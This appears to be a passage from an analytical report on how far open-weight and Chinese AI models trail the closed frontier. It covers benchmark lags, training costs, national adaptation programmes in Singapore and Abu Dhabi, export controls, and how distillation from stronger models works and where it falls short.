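The rest of the difference comes mostly from the uneven timing of releases. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, and it scores 151.0 in the Epoch AI data from September. The straight trend line passed 151 around the beginning of September 2025, about seven and a half months earlier. But the actual leaders were below the line that autumn. The best model in October was OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, at 150.3, and no model beat 151 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, five months before K2.6. The margins of error of K2.6 and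 Gemini 3 Pro overlap, so a more generous count might treat those two as level as well and measure from December 11, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro, which gives a lag of a little over four months.

Dividing by the trend gives a better estimate of how much progress the follower still has to make, because it smooths out accidents of timing. Counting from release dates is better for measuring how long a particular capability stayed exclusive to closed models. Neither method accounts for models that companies have finished but not released.

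### China and open weights

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, and the best Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The lag ranged from four to 14 months and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Epoch AI treated scores within one point of each other as equal.

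Open-weight models from all countries had a shorter lag over nearly the same period, averaging three months, or about 7 ECI points, from January 2023 to October 2025. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open, so this looks inconsistent with the seven-month figure. The difference is probably due in part to the American company Meta, which published some of the strongest open models in 2023 and 2024, before Chinese developers took the lead. The more generous definition of a tie explains some of the rest.

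The increase from three months to four between the two open-weight measurements is too small to count as a trend, particularly since the later one covers only five months. The average gap rose only from about 7 points to 8, and the 90 percent interval for the later figure runs from 7 to 11. Followers stayed roughly the same distance behind over three years in which the frontier advanced greatly, as the formula predicts when r is below g and little else changes.

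*What comes next with open models*, from the newsletter Interconnects, estimates a larger gap of six to 18 months throughout, and calls it remarkable that open developers have kept the gap so stable on far smaller budgets. This is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits with evidence that the standard tests overstate the abilities of open models.

### Public tests, private tests and hacking

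Developers can train models on tasks very similar to those in public benchmarks, and some of the benchmark questions may end up in the training data by accident. Outsiders never see the questions in private benchmarks.

Open models lag further behind closed ones on private tests than on public ones. The lag here is the time between the first closed model reaching a certain score on a test and the first open model reaching it. Across about 110 such comparisons on 17 benchmarks, the lag in spring 2026 was roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. On both kinds of test, it was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model, and has grown since.

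The comparison could overstate or understate the lag. Testers who want to keep their questions private usually run Chinese models through other companies' servers, where setup errors can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to some of the questions in one private mathematics test, which may have inflated the closed models' results. But real work may be even less like a public benchmark than private tests are, so the lag on the tasks customers care about could be longer. Epoch AI says its four-month estimate may be too low for the same reason.

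Government testers have looked most closely at hacking, where the lag determines how long defenders have to prepare. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The institute also ran simulated attacks on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In these, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute puts less weight on the second result because it rests on fewer tests.

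For most of 2025 the same institute had measured a lag of six to ten months, so open models appeared to be catching up. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on hacking. It found GLM-5.2's overall capability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months.

The British institute warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. By October the lag was no shorter. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 matched the scores that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on an index of hacking ability. Open models were also about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture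 assembly.

GLM-5.3 did narrow the gap in one skill, exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's security team gave models 100 tasks that required taking control of a program through a flaw in its code, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. GLM-5.3 fully succeeded in 4 percent of trials and Mythos Preview in 6 percent, while earlier models such as Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never did. An average lag can therefore hide when an open model first gains a capability, which is the moment that matters to a defender.

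### The Kimi models on a second index

The lag is often much shorter when measured with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The scores below are for Moonshot's models and the leading models on the same day. Artificial Analysis has revised the index, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Date (2026) | Moonshot's model | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| April 20 | Kimi K2.6: 54 | Best models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI: 57 each |
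| July 17 | Kimi K3: 57 | Claude Fable 5: 60; GPT-5.6 Sol: 59 |
| October 23 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 55 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58; Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon: 53 each |

The April figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026), and the July figures come from Artificial Analysis (2026) and its cost comparison. Willison reported the October figures and noted that no open model had ever scored so high relative to the frontier. K3.1 Pro beat three leading American models on the day it came out, but Moonshot had not yet published the weights, which it promised to do by November 4.

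Each time, Moonshot's new model was three points behind the best closed one. But the gap looks smallest on release day, when the follower has a new model and the leaders have not yet released their next ones. Five days after K3.1 Pro appeared, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place, nine points above Gemini 4 Argon and so seven above K3.1 Pro, though only selected users could try it. On November 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65, according to Artificial Analysis's page for that model. The gap had grown from three points to ten in less than three weeks.

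scaling01 found that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agent tasks and short programming problems, which are easy to practise for, and its weights are fixed by hand. The ECI infers each benchmark's difficulty from how all the models score, so a good result on a hard test counts for more. K3 was weak in advanced mathematics, where it scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model. Epoch AI put its ECI score at 157.3 by September, against 162.5 for Fable 5. scaling01 treats the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness and the ECI as a measure of general capability, which seems a fair way to reconcile them. A strong score on the Artificial Analysis index can reflect distillation as well as research.

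Trend lines on the two indexes also lead to opposite forecasts. The lines for China and the United States by scaling01, a pseudonymous analyst, cross in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never cross on the ECI. scaling01 also estimated a forward-looking lag, the time a follower will need to reach today's frontier. By that estimate, Moonshot and Z.ai would match Mythos Preview around the end of December 2026, almost nine months after its announcement in April.

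Such extrapolations have a poor record. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin used the shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis index to project that open models would reach the frontier on that date. On that day, K3.1 Pro was ten points behind Fable 5.2.

### Cycles

These forecasts fail partly because the frontier doesn't advance smoothly. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out long tasks on a computer. At the start of each era, a leading company finds something new and jumps ahead. Other developers then work out what it did, reproduce it and close the gap, until the next jump.

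Cloutier and colleagues chose benchmarks typical of each era and ran most of the tests themselves. In the first era, Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and no open model passed GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024. The reasoning era began in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview, and DeepSeek matched that model after 8.5 months. The agent era, which they date from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, had a shorter lag, with Kimi K2.6 catching up after 4.8 months. They conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era.

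Three observations are few to base a law on, and the last depends on the choice of starting model. Measured against GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, catching up took six months, and a fall from 8.5 months to six is not a halving. The calculation also measures only the time taken to match the model that opened the era, while the leaders go on releasing better ones. OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era. By the time an open model caught up with the agent era's first model, the leaders had probably released about as many newer ones as in the reasoning era, or more.

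The cycles fit the formula if g arrives in bursts. A breakthrough widens the gap at once, and copying then closes part of it at a rate that depends on k. The follower can therefore seem to have nearly caught up just before a breakthrough and to be hopelessly behind just after it. Cloutier and colleagues also caution that, although Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on their composite score, they still preferred Fable for daily work.

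Companies also hold back finished models. By the same account, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, and Anthropic may have had Mythos ready 114 days before it released Fable 5. A lag measured by release dates leaves out this delay. If American companies hold their models for longer than Chinese ones do, the gap between their internal models is larger than any published figure.

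### The price of an old level and the price of the frontier

The cost of running a model that reaches a given test score falls about 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026). In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents per question.

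Estimates vary with the method. An earlier study by Epoch AI found that prices fell nine-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, but it compared prices per token, the fragments of words that models read and write. Newer models often use many more tokens to answer the same question. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared the price of running whole benchmarks and found that it fell five- to ten-fold a year.

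Followers contribute a good deal to this decline. On the British test tasks that both DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28 at the developers' advertised prices, though DeepSeek's model was only five months newer. In August 2026, Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 27B, which is small enough to run on a good laptop. Willison noted that it scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point less than GLM-5.2, a model almost 28 times its size released two months earlier.

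The compute needed to train a model to a fixed level is harder to establish, because few companies disclose how much they used. One approach is to find the model that reached each score with the least training compute, and track how that minimum falls over time. By this method, for models released between 2023 and September 2025, the compute needed fell nearly 60-fold a year if one weights the score levels by judgement, and 16-fold if one takes the median. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven months after its Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed the older model with roughly a tenth of the training compute.

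Critics have good reasons to doubt the higher figure. The estimated fall ranges from two-fold to 30,000-fold across score levels, which suggests that a few unusual models have a large influence. Later models may also have been trained more specifically for the benchmarks, and reasoning models shift some of the cost from training to use. Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a yearly efficiency gain of about six-fold, though it was designed to measure progress at the frontier, not the speed of catching up. For a follower, a gain of six-fold to 20-fold a year seems plausible, with a wide margin of error on both sides.

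The cost of staying at the frontier is rising. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold. These sums include the cost of serving customers, so they overstate research spending, but a developer that wants to keep up has to match at least part of the growth.

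If the cost of training a model to a fixed level falls 16-fold a year, a follower seven months behind pays about a fifth of what the leader paid for the same capability. If the cost falls only three-fold a year, the follower pays about half. These savings are large, but if the leader's spending rises four-fold a year, the follower's must rise just as fast to keep the lag at seven months.

A follower with a fixed budget still improves every year, because the same money buys more capability, but its lag grows by about four months a year at the 16-fold rate. The lag would grow by three months a year at a 60-fold rate and by nearly seven at a three-fold rate. A government that pays once for a large cluster of chips can therefore get a respectable model and start with a short lag. Keeping the lag short requires spending that grows about as fast as the leaders' does, which is why Interconnects'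 *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-run gap as more a question of economics than of ability.

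## Open weights and published methods

A government that can't match the leaders' spending can still download a capable model for free. It gets a working product but little of the knowledge that went into making it. Late entrants have to get that knowledge elsewhere, often from published research.

### What comes with the file

A state that downloads a model's weights can run them on its own machines, train them further, pass copies to other agencies and keep them for good.

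In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce cut off foreign access to Anthropic's frontier models, Fortune (2026) reported. The order would not have affected a foreign hospital running a downloaded model. The department had withdrawn it by early July, according to a weekly trade bulletin from Shenzhen.

Anyone with a copy of the weights still needs suitable hardware to run it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights. At one byte each, they fill the memory of about twenty of Nvidia's H200 chips just to load the model, and serving many users takes far more. Moonshot itself ran short of capacity and stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling K3. Smaller models are much easier to run. *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, published by Singapore's national programme, AI Singapore, lists a memory requirement of about 51 gigabytes for a 27-billion-parameter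 model, which fits easily on a single H200.

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi is one of the few developers that publish almost everything, so its releases show what a weights file leaves out. In December 2025 it released a 70-billion-parameter model, along with the training data and a long account of how the team built it. According to that account, *K2-V2* (2025), the engineers started with 99 snapshots of the public web, then filtered them and removed duplicates, which left 6.4 billion documents. Adding other sources gave them about 12 trillion tokens of training text.

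The team also had to choose the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. Tests on a pilot model less than half a percent of the final size suggested lowering the rate smoothly to zero. In the full run, progress stalled once the rate fell below 1 percent of its peak, so they held it at a low, constant level instead. An engineer with only the finished weights could not discover that the original plan had failed, or why.

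James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, says in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that people confuse open-weight models with open-source ones, which should also come with enough information and code for outsiders to study how they work. Most developers don't release such details. Landay also warns that users might not know what is inside an open-weight model. A model on a machine with no internet connection can't send data to its maker, but hidden behaviour is hard to rule out without the training data.

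Open weights are quite different from the chip licences that Samsung and Taiwan's ITRI bought. Those licences taught the buyers how to make chips, in ITRI's case by training engineers in RCA's plants, but the buyers still had to build a factory and get it working. A state that downloads weights has a finished model on the first day and can copy it without limit, but downloading doesn't bring it into contact with anyone who knows how to make another. It can meet the standard for using far sooner than Samsung could, but it gets much less help towards following.

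Some suppliers do send help. Alibaba gave Singapore's programme a model and technical support with post-training, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba’s Qwen Powers AI Singapore’s latest LLM* (2025). Google provided computing infrastructure and training advice for a sister model, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*. This help resembles the old licences more closely, but both companies were teaching Singapore to adapt a model, not to pretrain one.

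### Post-training a foreign model in Abu Dhabi

Engineers can change a downloaded model a little or a lot. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that by March 2026 developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Most are probably light adaptations, made by post-training a Qwen model on selected examples.

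The United Arab Emirates went further with K2 Think, a reasoning system that MBZUAI released in September 2025. According to *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025), the team started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B because nobody had yet tuned it for reasoning, so it allowed a fair test of the team's own methods.

The team began with supervised fine-tuning, training the model on long worked solutions from a public dataset. Its success rate on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics contest, levelled off at about 79 percent, with most of the improvement in the first third of training. The team then used reinforcement learning, giving the model nearly 92,000 problems whose answers a computer could check and rewarding correct answers. This improved the AIME result by only 5 percent. The same reinforcement learning improved the original Qwen model's result by nearly 40 percent, but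 that version still scored well below the one trained on worked solutions first.

The team also improved how the system answers questions. A separate model drafts a plan, K2 Think writes three answers, and another model helps choose the best. Cheng and colleagues report that the system matched or beat much larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.1, on a combination of four mathematics benchmarks.

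The result is impressive for a team using public data, but it covers only a narrow set of skills. The team removed training problems that overlapped with the main benchmarks when it prepared the next version, so overlap may have raised the first version's scores. Much of the material also came from others. Alibaba had paid for the pretraining, another group had assembled the worked solutions, and DeepSeek had invented the reinforcement learning algorithm.

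### Continued pretraining in Singapore

Post-training changes how a model behaves, but it is a poor way to teach a language the model has barely seen. Continued pretraining works better. Engineers resume the first training stage with new text, such as millions of pages in Burmese or Tamil.

SEA-LION is Singapore's family of models for Southeast Asian languages. For the version released in November 2025, Singapore started from the open weights of Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba had pretrained on 36 trillion tokens. Singapore then trained the model on about 100 billion more tokens from a collection that covers English and seven regional languages, according to the model summary *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT*. This added less than 0.3 percent to the original training text.

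This small addition may have been enough for Singapore's purpose. Alibaba Cloud says the model ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, and that it runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. AI Singapore developed the tests itself, so the ranking is better evidence that the model meets its makers' goals than that it is strong in general. In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, Tan (2025), a senior minister of state, said that SEA-LION is not a frontier model but one "grounded in regional context." The whole national programme, which also pays for a second model, has a budget of S$70 million.

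Continued pretraining is also when a country is most likely to need the original training data. A model that trains only on new text tends to lose some of its old skills. Engineers can prevent this by mixing in some of the original data, a technique called replay, but Alibaba has not published that data. A team can substitute similar public text but can't be sure it is close enough. The *K2-V2* team published its data partly to spare later developers this guesswork.

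### Two opposite paths

Singapore trained its first SEA-LION models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, from scratch. It then moved to Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and TechNode (2025) reported in November that the programme had dropped Meta's models for Qwen. The May 2026 version involved no further pretraining. AI Singapore trained Qwen3.6-27B on the outputs of a much larger Qwen model and merged the weights of different versions into one. It warns that the resulting model has not been trained for safety.

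Singapore's programme reverses the import-then-indigenize sequence. This makes sense for a country that wants good service in regional languages, because each new foreign base model brings improvements that Singapore could not afford to produce. But the programme now depends more on Alibaba than its first version did on anyone, and its engineers get less practice at pretraining.

In January 2026, four months after releasing the first K2 Think, Abu Dhabi's MBZUAI rebuilt the system on its own K2-V2 model instead of a Chinese one. *K2 Think V2* (2026) reports using the same basic recipe as the original. The new base model alone nearly matched the first K2 Think, and post-training added four points on the Artificial Analysis index. The team could therefore apply what it had learned about post-training a Chinese model to its own.

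However, the same institute had trained base models before K2 Think, so its pretraining skill did not come from Qwen. It began the K2 Think project partly to learn how to extend those models. Because working on a foreign model helped a team that already knew how to build one, K2 Think is weak evidence that a country can start by adapting foreign models and learn pretraining later.

MBZUAI calls the new system "fully sovereign," but the team also drew on foreign models and data. It used a small model from the French company Mistral to turn web documents into about 950 billion words of question-and-answer text for pretraining. It chose a learning rate partly by looking at Meta's Llama 3, and took some science questions from an Nvidia dataset. Korea's competition ran into a dispute over similar foreign components. Building at home also meant giving up some performance, since K2-V2 only approached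 the level of Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model, released the previous spring.

A late entrant that wants to learn pretraining might do best to study a fully open model, even if a stronger open-weight model would be more useful to a ministry. The fully open model comes with its training data and a record of what went wrong during training, which the open-weight model lacks.

### Reproducing a result from its description

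Developers can also import ideas. When a laboratory announces a breakthrough, its competitors learn that the result is possible and roughly how it was achieved, even if the laboratory publishes nothing else.

According to Epoch AI, a small academic team got fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. The team knew the general design, but DeepMind published the exact architecture and training methods only on the day the team published its own system, RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 on a measure of accuracy on which AlphaFold 2 scored 90, and used roughly half as much training compute.

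Reasoning models spread in a similar way. Several laboratories, including DeepSeek with R1, followed OpenAI's o1 within months. Epoch AI reported hearsay that Anthropic had reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement.

The follower may also have used far less compute for training. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1 and that OpenAI used about ten times as many to train o1, not counting failed experiments in either case. The o1 figure is a guess that assumes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that post-training added relatively little. If the ratio is right, copying explains only part of it, because DeepSeek had also developed its own ways to save compute.

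DeepSeek then published its method, and others used it. Cheng and colleagues, in Abu Dhabi, say that their supervised fine-tuning follows the approach of DeepSeek's R1. An idea that OpenAI announced in September 2024 had thus reached Abu Dhabi through China a year later. The UAE learned more from China, which had recently caught up, than from OpenAI, which had the idea first.

Publication doesn't remove the delay. Epoch AI points out that even a developer that understood a new method on the day it appeared would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leaders kept improving. The leaders have also become more secretive. The *K2-V2* team writes that as models have grown more powerful, their data, infrastructure and training details have become "black boxes."

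### Leaders copy too

Followers that publish their work also help the leaders. Moonshot says K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning compute into capability because of design changes and better data and training. One of the design changes belongs to a family of techniques that academics had done much to develop since late 2024. Similar designs have since appeared in models from Alibaba and the American nonprofit Ai2, according to Interconnects.

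Suppose a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute discovers a method that doubles efficiency, and publishes it. Both sides can then use the method, so the leader still has ten times as much effective compute. In the formula for the lag, the discovery raises g as well as r, so the gap may not shrink at all. The follower narrows the gap only while the leader is slow to adopt the method, or if the method works better with less compute. Epoch AI suspects that many methods instead save more compute in larger training runs.

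One study of such spillovers in other industries, cited by Epoch AI, found that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 percent when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 percent. Market value is not the same as capability, but the finding suggests that spillovers are valuable but too small to make up for a ten-fold difference in compute.

Open weights and published methods may matter more among followers. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, notes that many Chinese laboratories build on one another's innovations. Sharing can spare each of them some exploration, which might help a group of poorer laboratories keep pace together, even if it helps none of them overtake a leader that reads the same papers.

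### Who controls the supply

A state can keep using a model it has downloaded, but nobody has promised to release the next one. Lambert thinks open models are the only way most nations will get a start in building their own AI, so the motives of the companies that release them matter a great deal.

According to Interconnects, most Chinese laboratories share OpenAI and Anthropic's core aim of building the best model they can. They released their weights to win users, attention and feedback abroad. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that a shortage of chips makes releasing weights more attractive. If Moonshot can't serve all its customers, other companies can run K3 for them, and Moonshot can still sell its own subscriptions and access. Both motives should weaken if a laboratory catches up and gets enough chips.

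Companies have moved both towards and away from open releases. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" in July 2024. By April 2026 Meta had reportedly discussed abandoning an open release of its largest Llama 4 model and was planning to keep its next generation closed, though it later apparently said that it would "eventually" offer open versions. The Chinese company Baidu moved from closed to open releases, citing DeepSeek's success as a reason. Alibaba had for two years published most of its models but kept the best ones closed, and in early 2026 it seemed to be moving further towards closed releases, according to Epoch AI. But in July it announced that it would publish the weights of a 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8.

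Governments can also intervene. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce held talks in early July 2026 with Alibaba, ByteDance and others about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including open ones. On July 17, Xi Jinping appeared to settle the matter at a conference in Shanghai, where he called on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (*Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi, 2026).

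The next point in the speech called for AI to stay secure and under human control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading the previous point without this one, arguing that Beijing wants both and has not decided how to balance them. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

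In October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed stricter rules in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), which would add 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The ministries took comments until November 15, but the requirement that companies register before selling a listed technology abroad or licensing it for use there took effect immediately.

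China's draft AI export controls exempt technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. A ministry spokesperson told Xinhua, the state news agency, that new open-source releases would get licences almost automatically. Installing a restricted model on a customer's machines abroad would count as an export, but online access to the same model would not. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registration within a week (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). That clearance covered open release and licensing abroad, since people in other countries could already use DeepSeek online (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026).

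The American order of June cut off online access. China's draft leaves online access alone and regulates the transfer of the technology, which a state needs if it wants a model under its own control. Beijing has so far used this power lightly, but it now has a licensing system that it could tighten quickly. Analysts quoted in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, say the list needs updating because China, which once relied on foreign technology, now also exports its own. Japan's shipbuilders refused to teach Hyundai for fear of creating a competitor, and China may come to see its own imitators the same way.

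Singapore has spread its risk. Its SEA-LION v4 family includes models based on Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and Apertus, a Swiss public model, according to the catalogue in AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4* and Google's account. If one supplier stopped publishing, the programme could switch to another, as it did when it left Llama. Each switch means repeating much of the adaptation. If all of them stopped, Singapore would keep its existing models but would have to go back to pretraining its own to get a better one.

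## Distillation from stronger models

The leading companies don't publish the weights of their best models, so a late entrant can't download those models. It can still distil them by sending them questions and training its own model on the replies. Engineers call the original model the teacher and the model trained on its replies the student.

### From prompts to a trained student

The engineer begins with a large set of prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the usual number is around a million, and that good prompts are now often harder to get than good answers. The engineer sends each prompt to the teacher and stores its response, preferably including the reasoning trace (the step-by-step working) as well as the final answer. After discarding the poor answers, the engineer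 trains the student to predict the remaining text one token at a time. The student has usually already been pretrained, so this kind of distillation is part of post-training.

The original method, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean published in 2015, uses more than the text. Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's and tries to reduce this number, called the loss:

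loss = −Σ p_teacher(token) × log p_student(token)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the loss is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. If the teacher gives "Canberra" 90 percent and "Sydney" 8 percent as the capital of Australia, the student learns both the right answer and the most probable wrong one.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that a company selling access to its model usually returns only the text, which rules out this method. The student can learn only from the token the teacher wrote, so the loss becomes −log p_student(that token). Averaged over a great many samples, this is equivalent to the original loss, but each token carries much less information. Several companies now also hide their models' reasoning traces or show only summaries.

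Training on stored answers has another weakness, which is that the student never practises on its own mistakes. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the answers. The teacher then scores each one by how likely it would have been to write the same thing. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, give the goal as making this quantity as large as possible, on average, over the student's own answers:

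log p_teacher(answer) − log p_student(answer)

The first term favours answers to which the teacher assigns high probability. The second stops the student from settling on a single answer for each question. The standard version needs the teacher's probabilities for text the teacher didn't write. Anyone who runs an open-weight teacher can get these probabilities, but a rival's paid service usually doesn't provide them.

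Zhang and colleagues tested how much a developer loses by having only a teacher's stored answers. They improved a small model with reinforcement learning, then used the improved model to teach the original. Training on stored answers brought the student up to its teacher's level, and on-policy distillation added nothing. They then tried a teacher that the student could not fully imitate, a much larger DeepSeek model that solved over 95 percent of a set of school mathematics problems. Training on that model's stored answers left the student well short. Their explanation is that a much stronger teacher rarely writes the kind of answer a limited student can learn.

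This suggests that the teacher's text alone is enough for a late entrant whose own model is nearly as capable as the teacher. A country starting with a small model loses more by not having the teacher's output probabilities.

### What closed models give away

Companies cannot fully prevent distillation by hiding their models' reasoning traces. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained student models on the reasoning summaries that commercial frontier models display, and the students still gained useful ability.

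Allouah and colleagues also tested defences that alter a teacher's output to make it worse training material. Earlier researchers had tested such defences on students that gave every training example equal weight. When Allouah and colleagues let the student give more weight to the examples that helped it most, it became about 50 percent more accurate on two standard sets of mathematics problems. The defences also make the teacher slower and more expensive to run. On one of the problem sets, the best existing defence increased the teacher's running time about 2.9-fold, and one that Allouah and colleagues designed increased it about 1.6-fold.

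These experiments used mathematics problems, so they are weak evidence of how well a defence would protect a frontier model's programming skills. But they show the difficulty companies face, because clear reasoning helps customers for the same reasons it helps a student model. A company that makes its model's reasoning less useful for distillation also makes it somewhat less useful to customers.

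### The savings

Wani, Page and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, give a simple way to estimate the compute needed for distillation. Producing the teacher's answers takes about 2 × (teacher's parameters) × (tokens) operations, and training the student on them takes about 6 × (student's parameters) × (tokens). For an 8-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1, they assume 600 million tokens of answers and get about 8.5 × 10²⁰ operations in total. Pretraining a model of the student's size takes about 1.7 × 10²⁴, roughly 2,000 times as much.

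Both inputs to this estimate are doubtful, though their errors push it in opposite directions. Epoch AI puts the answers used to distil R1 at about 4 billion tokens, and R1 uses only about 37 billion of its 685 billion parameters for each token. The larger problem is that the comparison leaves out the student's pretraining, which Alibaba had already done, so the estimate shows that adding reasoning by distillation takes very little compute when somebody else has pretrained the model.

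Distillation can greatly improve a small model's scores. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 30.4 percent on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science, and 10 percent on AIME, a school mathematics contest. After distillation from R1, it scored 49 and 50.4 percent, better than Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, which scored 46.7 and 22.5 percent.

A fairer measure of the saving is how much more pretraining compute a developer would need to reach the same score without a teacher. Epoch AI found that matching the gains from distilling R1 would take several times as much compute on GPQA and at least a hundred times as much on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. This gap is suspicious because it suggests that the saving depends heavily on the choice of test.

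Broader comparisons give smaller estimates of what distillation contributes. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of similar size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Ai2 had made other improvements too, so distillation accounts for at most a six-fold reduction in tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time.

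Epoch AI concludes from this patchy evidence that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of skills, but probably not ten-fold. Chinese developers face a roughly ten-fold compute handicap. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If distillation lets a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute perform as if it had a third, it helps a great deal but still leaves a large gap. The leaders also distil their own models, often from stronger ones they never release, so part of the saving goes to both sides.

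Distillation is also a way to import compute. By Wani and colleagues' formula, most of the operations go into producing the teacher's answers, and when the teacher is a commercial service, those operations run on the provider's chips. According to Interconnects, this is much of the attraction for Chinese laboratories, which have more money than they can legally spend on chips.

### Where students stop short

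The best public record of the limits of distillation comes from an experiment in which DeepSeek used R1's outputs to fine-tune Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. Epoch AI compiled the scores.

| Model | Parameters in use per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
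| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Every distilled model scored below its teacher, and the smaller ones trailed by much more. The gap was small on MATH and large on GPQA, which also tests knowledge of science. Small models have less room to store facts, and OpenAI's mini models are also weak on tests of recall. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of skills.

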